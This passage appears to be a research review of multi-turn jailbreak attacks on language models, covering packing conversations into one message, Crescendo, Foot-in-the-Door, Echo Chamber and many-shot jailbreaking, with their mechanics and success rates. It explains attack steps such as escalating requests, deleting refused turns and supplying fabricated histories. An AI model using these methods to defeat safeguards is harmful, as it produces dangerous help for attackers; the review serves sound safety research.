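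Taking the best of the three layouts made a much larger difference on ATTACK_600. The biggest reported gain was 30.7 points on GPT-4o-mini, from 65.0% to 95.7%, though no single layout gained more than 13.2 points on that model. On Llama 3 70B, the best single layout gained 7.9 points, while the best of three gained 28.4. The layouts' successes overlapped less on these conversations, so trying all three helped more.

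### More answers, but fewer complete ones

Packing looks less effective under a stricter standard that Ha and colleagues also reported, which counts only replies that got the maximum score of 1. The original 537 conversations did better than the packed versions in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and layout, and packing lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points on average. The drop was largest on GPT-4o-mini, from 31.7% for the conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% for the packed versions. The only clear exception was the code-like layout on GPT-4o, where packing raised the rate from 39.3% to 44.7%.

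Packed messages got some harmful help about as often as the conversations did, but got the most harmful replies less often. One likely reason is that a model answering five questions in one reply gives each less space than it would in a separate reply.

The judge also scored different material in the two formats. It scored only the last reply in a conversation, while the single reply to a packed message could answer every message in the list. If a model gave a harmful answer to an early question and then declined the final one, the packed version could count as a success and the conversation as a failure. With a cutoff as low as 0.25, this might account for some of the packed versions' successes, though nobody seems to have checked how many.

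### The conversations were already scripts

The 537 conversations come from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Testers wrote them while chatting with specially defended models, and the team removed all the models' replies before publishing them. Ha and colleagues therefore had only the testers' messages, which they replayed as a fixed script while each target model wrote new replies.

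The 71.5% on GPT-4o is therefore the success rate of a scripted attack, and a human attacker who could adapt each message to the model's replies could have done better. Packing the messages into one removes the real replies between them, so the experiment is a reasonable test of what those replies contribute. It can't measure the value of adapting to the replies, because neither version let the attacker do so.

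*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* gives some idea of how much a fixed script can understate a model's vulnerability. Its fixed tests, taken from existing benchmarks, found few or no failures on newer models. An attacker model trained by trial and error against each target succeeded an average of 77% of the time on the jailbreaking task. The training took up to a few thousand queries, so much of that advantage came from repeated attempts against the target. Still, a script may fail on a new model only because it is out of date.

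Li and colleagues found that 91.6% of their testers' successful attacks on a standard set of harmful requests took more than one turn, and suggested condensing such attacks into one message as future work. The testers could use as many turns as they liked within 30 minutes and had no reason to be brief, so these attacks may have taken more turns than they needed. The success of packed versions suggests that many of these requests didn't need a conversation once someone had worked out what to write.

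### Which tactics need a real exchange

Some tactics should depend on conversation more than others. An instruction to play a character works much the same way when the attacker's turns are listed in a single message, but a response to a refusal makes little sense there because the model has not yet had a chance to refuse.

In an appendix, Ha and colleagues sorted the conversations by tactic and counted how many rose, stayed high, or fell after packing. A conversation "rose" if its score went from near 0 to at least 0.75, "stayed high" if it scored at least 0.75 in both formats, and "fell" if it dropped from at least 0.75 to 0. The table shows six of the 26 tactics. The rest in each row fit none of these categories.

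| Tactic | Conversations | Rose | Stayed high | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to continue after a refusal | 18 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Inventing a moral dilemma | 77 | 13 | 40 | 4 |
| Giving the model a personality | 92 | 12 | 68 | 4 |
| Using coded or indirect references | 51 | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| Adding irrelevant instructions | 39 | 12 | 18 | 1 |
| Prescribing a format for the answer | 226 | 43 | 140 | 0 |

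Ha and colleagues conclude that the first two tactics rely heavily on conversation. This is plausible, but their counts hardly support it. Continuing after a refusal is first on their list of tactics that lose strength, but only because one conversation out of 18 did. Two others gained strength, and ten remained highly effective. Among the moral dilemmas, more than three times as many gained strength as lost it.

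The use of replayed conversations may explain why packing them into one message weakened the tactic of responding to refusals so little. The tester wrote the response after a different model refused. If the new target didn't refuse at the same point, the response was already out of place in the replayed conversation, so packing could do little further harm. Testing this tactic would require a live attacker who responds to refusals as they happen.

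The claim that many tactics still work when packed into one message is better supported. Personalities, coded references and prescribed formats are all in the attacker's own text, and between 62% and 74% of the conversations that used them scored high both as conversations and as single messages. Irrelevant instructions had the largest relative tendency to become more effective when packed. But most conversations combined several tactics, so the counts can't show the effect of any one tactic. The paper also doesn't specify which model or layout the counts come from. If they use the best of three layouts, drops in score would be rare for every tactic, because a request would have to fail in all three.

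### Newer models

Some of the same researchers later tested packed messages on newer models, but did not run the original conversations for comparison. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose new layouts. They then tested two of these and the three old ones on five models, using 100 packed conversations for each combination of layout and model. They also raised the cutoff for success from 0.25 to 0.70. The average success rate was 64.8% on Qwen3-235B, 64.4% on GPT-4.1, 47.0% on Claude 4 Sonnet, and zero on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

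There are reasons to doubt that the zeros mean developers had learned to stop these attacks by 2025. Six of the 12 sources for the pool of conversations were collections of people asking for ordinary help. The team's program chose evenly among the sources, and the judge was told to assess whether a reply met the user's request. If the five-model test sampled from the pool this way, about half the conversations may have been harmless, and a good answer to an ordinary question could have counted as a jailbreak.

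That would inflate the rates on the first three models. It would also make the zeros very hard to explain, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro should have answered the ordinary questions too. The team reports that those two models refused more often, but a model would have to refuse almost everything to score zero in 500 attempts. A technical fault or a different mix of conversations seems at least as likely an explanation as refusals.

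The search for better layouts brought little improvement. The two new ones averaged 36.6% and 33.2% across the five models, while the three old ones averaged between 34.6% and 36.0%. The judge also tended to give longer replies higher scores, with a correlation of 0.34 between length and score on GPT-4.1. If scoring in the original experiment had a similar tendency, and answering several questions at once made replies longer, the packed versions would have had an advantage.

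### Leaving messages out

An attacker may not need to pack every message from the conversation into one. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks by two automated methods and removed messages from the beginning. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. They looked for the smallest number of final messages that did as well as the full attack.

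In more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message would have worked alone. The average share of messages needed was 0.73 with one method and 0.68 with the other. Each attack needed either half its messages or all of them, so if s is the share of attacks that needed only the last message, the average is 0.5s + (1 − s). This gives s = 54% for the first method and 64% for the second. Longer attacks depended more on earlier messages. In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the average attack needed between two and three of its five messages.

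These figures probably overstate how much an attacker can remove. Each shorter version is another attempt with fresh replies, so one may succeed by luck, as one of three layouts may. Wei and colleagues note that repeating each replay would give more reliable estimates. They also stress that finding an attack is different from replaying it. Both methods write each message after seeing the target's earlier replies, so the attacker may have needed the conversation to write even a last message that works alone.

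Earlier messages can even make an attack less likely to succeed. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues took failed attacks back to their most successful point and continued from there, either with all the earlier messages or with only the ones that seemed necessary. The shorter history did better on all six models tested. With one of the attack methods, the final success rate was 33.9% with the shorter history and 25.1% with the full one on GPT-5.6 Luna, and 63.5% and 54.7% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Finding the shorter history required extra replays, so part of its advantage may have come from more attempts.

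## How do gradual escalation attacks work, and do they have a one-message equivalent?

In a gradual escalation attack, the attacker works up to the forbidden request by building on the model's replies, and backs up when the model refuses. This has only a partial one-message equivalent. An attacker can put a fixed list of questions, or even the transcript of a finished conversation, into one message, and both often still work. But attackers often need the model's replies to work out what to ask next, and they can't do that within a single message.

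### How Crescendo works

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced the best-known attack of this kind, which they call Crescendo.

Suppose the bookshop customer uses gradual escalation to learn who the murderer is. The customer first asks how detective writers hide clues, and the chatbot describes some common techniques. The customer then asks for examples from this novel and gets a list that includes a muddy glove and a stopped clock. Next, the customer asks which characters the second item on the list could point to, and then which of them fits best with everything so far. The customer never asks who the murderer is, and the last two questions make little sense without the chatbot's replies.

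If the chatbot declines, the customer edits the last message and tries something gentler. Many chat services allow such edits, which remove the refusal from the history the chatbot uses for its next reply.

Each message in a gradual escalation attack can look ordinary. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector on groups of three user messages from successful Crescendo attacks, and the detector rated them less suspicious than ordinary chat.

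Russinovich and colleagues also built a program that runs the attack automatically. GPT-4, acting as the attacker, writes each message after receiving the goal, some examples of successful attacks, a summary of the target's last reply, and a score for how close that reply came to the goal. When the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, so the attacker can use the failed attempt to write its next message. Each run allows up to ten rounds and ten such deletions.

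A saved Crescendo conversation can make the attack look easier than it was. The recordings that *PsychoPass* (2026) analyses, for example, leave out the branches the attacker abandoned.

Researchers now use the name "Crescendo" for attacks that adapt to very different degrees. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) ran Crescendo as five messages, took the first four from a prepared bank, and allowed at most two substitutions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used the version that deletes refused turns, with 20 attempts of up to ten turns for each goal. A success rate for "Crescendo" could therefore come from a nearly fixed script or a long adaptive search.

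### What the original experiments found

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with four other attacks on 50 harmful requests. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single message. The many-shot attack fills one long message with examples of harmful requests and answers. The Contextual Interaction Attack and Chain of Attack use several turns. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the percentage of requests with at least one success.

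| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2 (98) | 82.6 (100) |
| PAIR | 40.0 (76) | 33.0 (80) |
| Many-shot | 37.0 (86) | 35.4 (88) |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6 (82) | 42.4 (92) |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0 (22) | 24.0 (24) |

In the paper's summary, Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 is 29–61%. These figures match Crescendo's lead divided by its own success rate. For example, (56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 is 29%. In percentage points, the lead was 16 to 34. Counting requests with at least one success, Crescendo led the many-shot attack by 12 points, or six requests out of 50.

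GPT-4 was also the judge. It sometimes judged that a reply had completed the task but did not mark it as a success, so the team had GPT-4 review its own verdicts and reverse those with faulty reasoning. This probably raised the measured success rates, but the team judged every attack the same way, so it doesn't obviously favour Crescendo. They also checked the highest-scoring replies by hand.

Some of the successes took only one turn, so they involved no escalation and would also count as single-turn jailbreaks. In a further test of 15 requests on five models, the team recorded the fewest turns that any successful run needed for each pairing of request and model. In 13 of the 75 pairings, that number was one. Nine of those 13 involved requests for misleading articles about climate change, an election or vaccines.

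The team also tested the effect of the earlier turns in a three-message attack on Llama 2 70B that sought a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with a word that usually signals agreement. This was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the earlier turns were kept but the last message named the type of word directly instead of referring back to it.

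This suggests that both the harmless opening and the indirect reference mattered. But it is one short example on a model from 2023, and starting with an agreeable word doesn't mean the model would finish the answer. All three questions would also fit in one message, and the reference would still be clear because the second question introduces the word, but the team did not test that version.

Two other experiments help show how much the attacker gains by reacting. In the first, the team limited the number of retreats against GPT-4. The attack succeeded every time on one task with no retreats, but other tasks became much harder, and doubling the number of rounds to 20 only partly made up for the loss.

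In the second, they sent GPT-4 and Gemini Pro unchanged questions that had worked on other models. Most tasks still succeeded at least sometimes, and one did so at least 90% of the time on both models. Two others fell to almost zero. Attacks written for the target generally did better, as expected if adapting helps. But some of the replayed questions referred to replies that the new target had never given, so the team treats the results as a lower bound on how well the attack transfers.

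### Foot-in-the-Door escalates the request

In Crescendo, the topic moves gradually towards the goal. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the request itself more harmful at each step. A helper model writes 12 versions of the request in advance, from mild to explicit, and a program sends them in order.

The name comes from psychology. In a 1966 experiment, people who had first agreed to display a small road-safety sign were more willing to put up a large one later. Weng and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier compliance has a similar effect on its later replies. The opening request is less innocent than Crescendo's. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, replies to the mildest version already averaged 2.3, and replies to the last version averaged 4.2.

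When the target refuses a step, the program deletes that step and checks the target's previous reply. If that reply was more cautious than the question required, the program prompts the target to revise it. Otherwise, the program inserts a new question between the last one the target accepted and the one it refused.

The team tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They made three attempts per request and used about 16 messages for each on average. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on an average of 94% of requests from JailbreakBench and 91% from HarmBench. When GPT-4o was the target, the success rates were 88% and 84% in the results table but 93% and 90% in the text, and the averages are consistent with the table.

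Without the steps that respond to refusals, the attack is close to a fixed list of increasingly harmful questions. Removing those steps lowered its success rate on JailbreakBench from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B. So the prepared questions accounted for most of the attack's success on both models, but responding to refusals helped a great deal, especially on Llama 3 8B.

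Weng and colleagues also shortened the conversations. The attack worked almost as well without the mildest questions, as long as the remaining ones still escalated gradually. It worked much less well when they kept the mild questions and then jumped straight to the most harmful one. The gradual escalation at the end seems to matter more here than the harmless beginning, whereas the three-message Crescendo example needed every step.

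### Echo Chamber escalates the model's own text

*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that builds on passages the model has written. The attacker starts with words that hint at the forbidden subject and the kind of document they want, and asks for several continuations. They then pick the passage closest to their goal and keep asking the model to expand on it. The bookshop customer could ask for a few short scenes set on the night of the murder, choose the one in which the butler behaves oddly, and ask for more about its second paragraph.

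The team, most of whom work at the security company NeuralTrust, tested 12 requests on seven GPT and Gemini models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The program continues until it succeeds or reaches a turn limit, which the description of the experiment doesn't include. Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for DAN, an old single-turn jailbreak. In separate manual tests on five models, with up to four attempts per task, Echo Chamber succeeded in 14 of 15 cases.

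The automated test was small, with twelve requests tried on seven models for a total of 84 combinations. Crescendo's 28.6% success rate corresponds to 24 successes. Echo Chamber's 45.0% doesn't match any whole number out of 84, but 36 out of 80 fits both the total and the breakdown by type of harm, so four attempts seem to be missing. Counting them as failures would lower Echo Chamber's rate only to 42.9%, still well above Crescendo's. Crescendo did better on fraud and manipulation, however, succeeding 66.7% of the time compared with 50.0% for Echo Chamber.

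The headline rates for the three attacks are not comparable. Crescendo's 56.2% is a share of attempts on GPT-4, Foot-in-the-Door's 94% was measured on mostly small models with up to three attempts per request, and Echo Chamber's 45.0% comes from newer models.

### What fits in one message

Gibbs and colleagues left attacks like Crescendo out of their matched comparison. They note that these attacks are by definition poorly suited to a single message, which makes the effect of format hard to isolate. Later messages in these attacks build on the model's replies, which do not exist yet when the attacker writes the first message. Some parts of an escalation depend on those replies much more than others.

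A fixed series of questions is easy to pack into one message. Ha and colleagues did this with human-written conversations, most of which still worked. One could do the same with Foot-in-the-Door's 12 prepared questions or the nearly scripted version of Crescendo. In the published example of Echo Chamber, the attacker already carries out the first three of its five steps in one message.

A question that refers back to an earlier answer can still work when both questions are packed into one message. The bookshop customer could ask for a list of clues and, in the same message, ask which character the second clue points to. The chatbot would write the list before answering the second question, so "the second clue" would be clear. This stops working when the attacker needs to know what the first answer says before writing the next question. For example, the customer wouldn't know to ask about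 the muddy glove until the chatbot had mentioned it.

An attacker can also put a finished conversation, including the model's replies, into one message. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tried this with five successful Crescendo conversations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They put everything before the final reply into a single user message, and the attack generally still worked on two versions of Llama 3 8B. Aqrawi (2024), in *Well, that escalated quickly*, proposes a similar attack that uses a single message written to imitate a long escalating dialogue.

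The test by Bullwinkel and colleagues comes closest to a matched comparison for Crescendo, but it covers only five conversations, all chosen because the attack had already succeeded in them. It can't be used to estimate how often an attacker who starts with one message would succeed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not consider the packed version a practical attack because the attacker has to supply the replies. But an attacker might be able to get them from a different model. Weng and colleagues took complete conversations from attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and gave them to other models as fabricated histories. The attack succeeded on 76% of requests with Mistral 7B and 70% with GPT-4o-mini. The replies therefore need not come from the target, although this test kept the conversation format and still required running the full attack on another model first.

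A single message can't include the attacker's reactions to the model's replies, such as choosing the best of several passages, following up an unexpected detail, or easing off after a refusal. But an attacker can react between separate single-turn attempts, as PAIR does when it rewrites a failed message and sends the new version in a fresh conversation. Crescendo does much the same with its latest question when it retreats, but it keeps the earlier steps that worked, while PAIR has to get the whole request accepted at once.

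### Why comparisons with single-turn attacks are hard to interpret

An adaptive escalation has no exact one-message version, so researchers usually compare it with a single-turn attack that has different content. If the escalation succeeds more often, the cause could be the multi-turn format, better content, or both.

Echo Chamber and DAN differ greatly in content. DAN is a fixed text that has circulated publicly for years, so developers have had plenty of time to train models to refuse it. It never succeeded on the GPT models in the test. Echo Chamber writes new text for each request and responds to the target. Because of these differences, its lead of more than 35 points over DAN is very weak evidence about whether spreading an attack over several turns helps.

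Crescendo's comparison with the many-shot attack has a different weakness. The original attack relied on examples from a private model, so Russinovich and colleagues had to take examples from another dataset. They also used 100 examples instead of 128 to fit GPT-4's limits. Both changes may have made the single-turn attack weaker than the version its inventors tested.

Weng and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that conversations beat single messages either. The best single-turn attack they compared with Foot-in-the-Door rewrites the request and places it inside an invented scenario. It succeeded on an average of 75% of JailbreakBench requests, well below Foot-in-the-Door's 94% but above the 59% and 28% for the two other multi-turn attacks they tested.

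Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They asked for the same harmful content directly, repeatedly with small changes in wording, or at the end of a gradual escalation. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama 3.3 70B. The repeated requests produced conversations of similar length, so conversation length and persistence can't explain most of the gain. This is good evidence that the escalating questions help the attacker. But the direct request did not contain those questions, so the test doesn't show whether they need to be sent in separate messages.

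In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the preparatory questions in a scripted attack. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order.

| Target model | Steadily more harmful | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |

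Gradual escalation clearly helped on Llama 3, but random order worked just as well on Mistral and nearly as well on Gemma. On Vicuna, mild questions alone were enough. All the rates are multiples of two, which suggests about 50 requests per cell, so the six-point gap on Gemma could easily be chance. The questions are fixed beforehand, so someone could send them all in a single message to measure the effect of format directly. Li and colleagues compared only different orders within a conversation.

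*AMT-X* points out that two runs of a fully adaptive attack can take quite different paths, so researchers have no fixed text to hold constant. The paper's own attack follows set phases, and the team tested stopping it early. On six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, the attack succeeded in 29% to 36% of 42 cases when it stopped after one of the early phases, and in 98% when it could continue. Some of that drop would occur even if the early phases did nothing to weaken the model's refusals, because an attack that stops early never reaches the phases that recast the request and press for a full answer.

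A fairer test would compare an attacker who improves a single message with one who develops a conversation, giving both the same helper model, goals, judge and number of messages. The original test of Crescendo against PAIR comes fairly close, since GPT-4 wrote both attacks and the same judges scored them. Crescendo led by 16 points on GPT-4 and by 50 on Gemini Pro. However, the two methods sent different content, and ten runs of each may not have involved the same number of messages. Zhang and colleagues found that equalising message budgets and judges substantially changed the ranking even among multi-turn attacks.

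## What does the earlier conversation change in the model's answer?

Earlier turns can make a model more willing to answer the last message, but can also make that message harder to follow. The content of the earlier replies can matter a great deal, and seems to matter much more than who wrote them. Researchers are less sure why, and several of the proposed effects could occur in the same conversation.

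| Proposed effect of the earlier turns | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| No message looks harmful by itself | One very small causal test, otherwise correlation |
| The model stays consistent with its earlier replies | Causal tests show that replies matter, but none isolates consistency |
| Many examples of compliance set a pattern | Causal tests, with different results on different models |
| Long text weakens refusal | Causal tests, with effects in both directions |
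| The request becomes harder to follow | Causal tests on harmless tasks, mostly inference for jailbreaks |

In a causal test, researchers change one part of the input and see whether the answer changes. Correlational evidence shows only that successful attacks differ from failed ones, and that difference may not be the reason they succeeded.

### Does the target have to write the replies itself?

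In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) took harmful conversations from one model and continued them on another, the target. For each request, a helper model wrote six scripts of four messages each. The team sent these to Qwen1.5-72B, the most easily jailbroken of the eight models they tried, and kept the conversations in which it gave harmful answers. They then gave the target one of these conversations as if it were the target's own history, followed by a fixed message that asked for more detail without naming the subject. If the target refused, they tried the next conversation.

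This is like the bookshop customer getting another shop's chatbot to reveal the murderer, then passing that conversation off to the first chatbot as its own and asking it to continue.

Across seven targets, the attack succeeded on 81.0% to 98.3% of 520 requests. When the team sent the same requests plainly, at most 1.3% succeeded. Lenient scoring probably doesn't explain the difference, because a success required GPT-4, a trained classifier and at least three of five human specialists to agree. Extra attempts may explain some of it, since the attacker could try up to six histories per request.

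So earlier replies can affect the target's answer even if the target did not write them, as the transferred Foot-in-the-Door conversations had already suggested. A model receives its own earlier replies only as labelled text, so it has little basis for telling them apart from another model's replies with the same label.

Hao and colleagues suggest that the target treats the replies as its own and continues to stay consistent with them. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they always labelled the replies as the target's. A better test would also label the same replies as a different assistant's. The fixed last message also told the target not to refuse, and the team did not measure how much this instruction contributed.

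The target model may not have added much, either. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, its answers averaged only 0.06 to 0.39 points higher than the histories it was continuing. The answers were not copies, but the attacker already had a harmful answer from the first model.

Arif and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the earlier replies, using an attack that collects one-word answers. On Llama 3.1 8B with four such words, the attack succeeded on 71.7% of requests when the model supplied the words and 71.5% when the attacker inserted them. The model's own words worked better when there were one or two, and the inserted words worked better when there were five or more. The words themselves also differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate authorship, but it shows no sign that the target's own replies are especially effective.

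Real replies may still help the attacker in another way. Hao and colleagues sent Qwen1.5-72B the same four scripted messages in one, two, three or four turns. The success rates were 72.1%, 90.8%, 94.6% and 100%, respectively. On a second set of 100 requests, they were 67%, 85%, 95% and 100%.

This is good evidence that dividing the text helped on that model. It doesn't show whether the replies between the messages caused the gain or the model was less likely to refuse when given less of the plan at once. The team also chose this model because it was easy to jailbreak, and designed the scripts for four turns.

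### Does the build-up have to look harmless?

Openly harmful conversation histories worked much worse than subtle ones in an experiment by Hao and colleagues. When they replaced their own histories with ones produced by two other attacks, success on the 520 requests fell to between 17.9% and 21.9% with one attack and between 30.4% and 63.5% with the other. They found the replacement histories obviously harmful. This suggests that models don't simply continue whatever they seem to have started, because then an openly harmful history should work at least as well as a subtle one.

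The first of these attacks disguises the request in a single message. It succeeded on 89.2% of requests when sent directly to GPT-4. When the team instead gave GPT-4 the attack's successful exchanges with Qwen1.5-72B as conversation history, the success rate was only 20.8%. A record of an earlier harmful answer was therefore not enough to make GPT-4 give another. However, the histories differed in other ways besides how harmful they looked, and the weaker attacks may have supplied fewer histories to try.

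The swear-word test of Crescendo changed fewer things at once. In that test, a more direct last message was enough to undo the effect of the earlier turns, but this was only one example on one old model.

Not every message in a successful attack looks harmless. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained a model to carry out multi-turn attacks and used a classifier to rate each of its messages without the surrounding conversation. The table gives the ratings for successful attacks on two targets. The remaining messages fell into a middle category.

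| Target model | First message: safe | First message: unsafe | Fifth message: safe | Fifth message: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87% | 2% | 20% | 46% |

By the fifth message, most of the attacker's text to Qwen was rated unsafe even in isolation, yet the attacks still succeeded. A harmless appearance may help early on, but either something about the conversation also helps the later messages succeed, or Qwen would have answered them anyway. The ratings come from finished attacks, so they can't show which explanation is right. In successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the attacker stayed cautious for longer.

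Researchers have also looked for the effect inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave two versions of Llama 3 8B different amounts of the conversation history from Crescendo attacks and recorded their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. With only the last turn, the activations formed a separate cluster. With the full conversation, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless material than to those for harmful material. The team suggests that Crescendo may work because the model never represents the exchange as harmful and so doesn't refuse.

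Arif and colleagues measured something similar as their one-word answers accumulated. They averaged the activations for 50 harmful requests and for 50 ordinary ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction", d. For any later activation h, they calculated

r = hᵀd / ‖d‖

which is high when h resembles the activations for refused requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, this number started high for plain harmful requests and fell below zero during the attack. It generally fell further as the attack added words, and success tended to rise with it.

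In both studies, changing the earlier conversation changed the model's activations, but neither study shows that the change in activations caused the harmful answer. To test that, researchers would need to alter the activations directly and see whether the model refused again.

In Arif and colleagues' measure, d may partly reflect the subject of a message instead of the model's tendency to refuse, because all the refused requests were harmful and all the answered ones were ordinary. They also chose the model layer where the attack and the plain request differed most, which makes the difference look as large as possible.

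### Many invented exchanges in one message

Many-shot jailbreaking is a single-turn attack that uses a fake conversation. The attacker writes one long message, most of which is an invented dialogue where an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this on Claude 2.0 and other models of the time. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of questions and answers, shuffled them, and varied how many they included. On the tasks tested with Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. On questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

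The relation between the number of examples, n, and the attack's effectiveness follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n⁻ᵅ + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, and E is the average over many questions. The left side is large when the harmful reply is unlikely and approaches zero as that reply becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the left side falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the level that remains however many examples there are.

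Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 0, α is 0.5 and the left side is 4 with 16 examples. Each time the attacker quadruples the number of examples, the left side halves.

| Examples | Left side of the equation | Approximate probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2% |
| 64 | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 61% |

The attack seems to barely work at first and then becomes effective, even though the underlying relation never changes. A developer who tested only short versions could easily miss this.

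Anil and colleagues think that many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input. Like the jailbreaks, harmless tasks such as trivia questions followed power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples, as we would expect if larger models learn better from examples. These similarities suggest a shared ability but don't prove it, because two processes can follow the same kind of curve for different reasons.

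Changing the examples gave stronger evidence. When the real question was about deception, the attack failed if all the examples were about discrimination, but if they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples about deception. The attack on Claude 2.0 apparently needed examples of harmful questions being answered on a broad range of subjects, and a long text with a narrower range was not enough.

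The speaker labels mattered less than the consistency explanation suggests. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In a test where the harmful behaviour was insulting the user, none of these changes altered α much, and the attack seemed to become slightly more effective. If the attack worked mainly because the model stays consistent with its own past replies, attributing those replies to the user should have weakened it.

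### What later studies found

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found a larger effect of labels on Llama 3.1 8B when it compared attacks that used the model's real speaker labels with attacks that used made-up ones. The made-up labels reduced the benefit of additional examples on three sets of harmful questions. On the insults task, they made the attack less effective overall, but each additional example helped as much as with the real ones. The two papers therefore agree about α on the one kind of task they share. Labels may matter more when the model has to answer harmful questions than when it has to produce insults.

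Two studies disagree about whether training can change α, the rate at which additional examples help the attacker. Anil and colleagues trained models on attacks with up to ten examples and tested some of them with up to 30. The training made harmful replies less likely at the start, but adding examples helped the attacker as quickly as before. After Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on attacks with between eight and 65 examples, adding examples helped the attacker much more slowly or not at all.

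One possible reason is the length of the attacks in training. Ackerman and Panickssery tested at most 48 examples, a length their training had already covered, while Anil and colleagues tested attacks much longer than those they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery's newer result may show that a model can learn to resist attacks of familiar length, but not that it would resist hundreds of examples. For one dataset, they project that jailbreaks would start again at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as they could fit in.

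The original numbers are also old. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary published with the research, says the company had already warned other developers and added protections to its own systems. *PANDAS* (2025) tested five open-weight models released after the attack became known and found that more examples do not always help the attacker. The paper says this may be because developers had trained against attacks with a particular number of examples.

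### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding examples also makes the text longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effects of number and length on Llama and Qwen models. They built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful exchanges, with each set 128,000 tokens long, and found that the attacks' success depended mainly on the length of the text and much less on the number of exchanges.

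They then replaced the harmful exchanges with harmless ones, ordinary prose, or meaningless filler. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked better than harmful ones at every length, and filler often worked at least as well as the harmful exchanges. This is hard to explain if the model has to learn a pattern of harmful answers from the text. Harmless exchanges could still teach a pattern of always answering, but the filler contains no answers.

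These results don't establish that length alone defeats refusal, because the main tests began with an instruction meant to jailbreak the model. When the instruction was to behave safely, the models mostly resisted, though they resisted less near the maximum length. Filler may therefore strengthen an existing jailbreak without being one itself.

Success also didn't rise steadily with length. With question-and-answer examples, it was high at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum. With ordinary prose, most models had their first weak point later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. If length alone weakened refusal, we would expect a smoother increase.

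Training may explain the contrast with Claude 2.0. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before its instruction training, when harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as the pattern explanation predicts. After training, the model resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so it may have learned to recognise the harmful examples without learning to resist other long inputs.

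*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents refused harmful and harmless tasks when up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text, but no jailbreak, were added. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no added text and almost 40% with 200,000 random tokens. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the text grew, but the paper reports its final rate inconsistently, as about 10% in the abstract and half the original rate in the results section.

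The team added text while keeping the task the same, so this test measures the text's causal effect. The results don't support a general rule that long context weakens refusal. The test also differs from an ordinary conversation, because the refusal rates come from tests with random tokens placed after the task, whereas earlier turns come before the latest message. On the two models where the team compared positions, text placed before the task reduced performance less than text placed after it.

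### How much does each turn contribute?

Many individual turns in a successful attack may be unnecessary. He et al. took finished attacks, removed one earlier message and its reply, and left a note that part of the dialogue was missing. They sent the same last message and checked whether the outcome changed.

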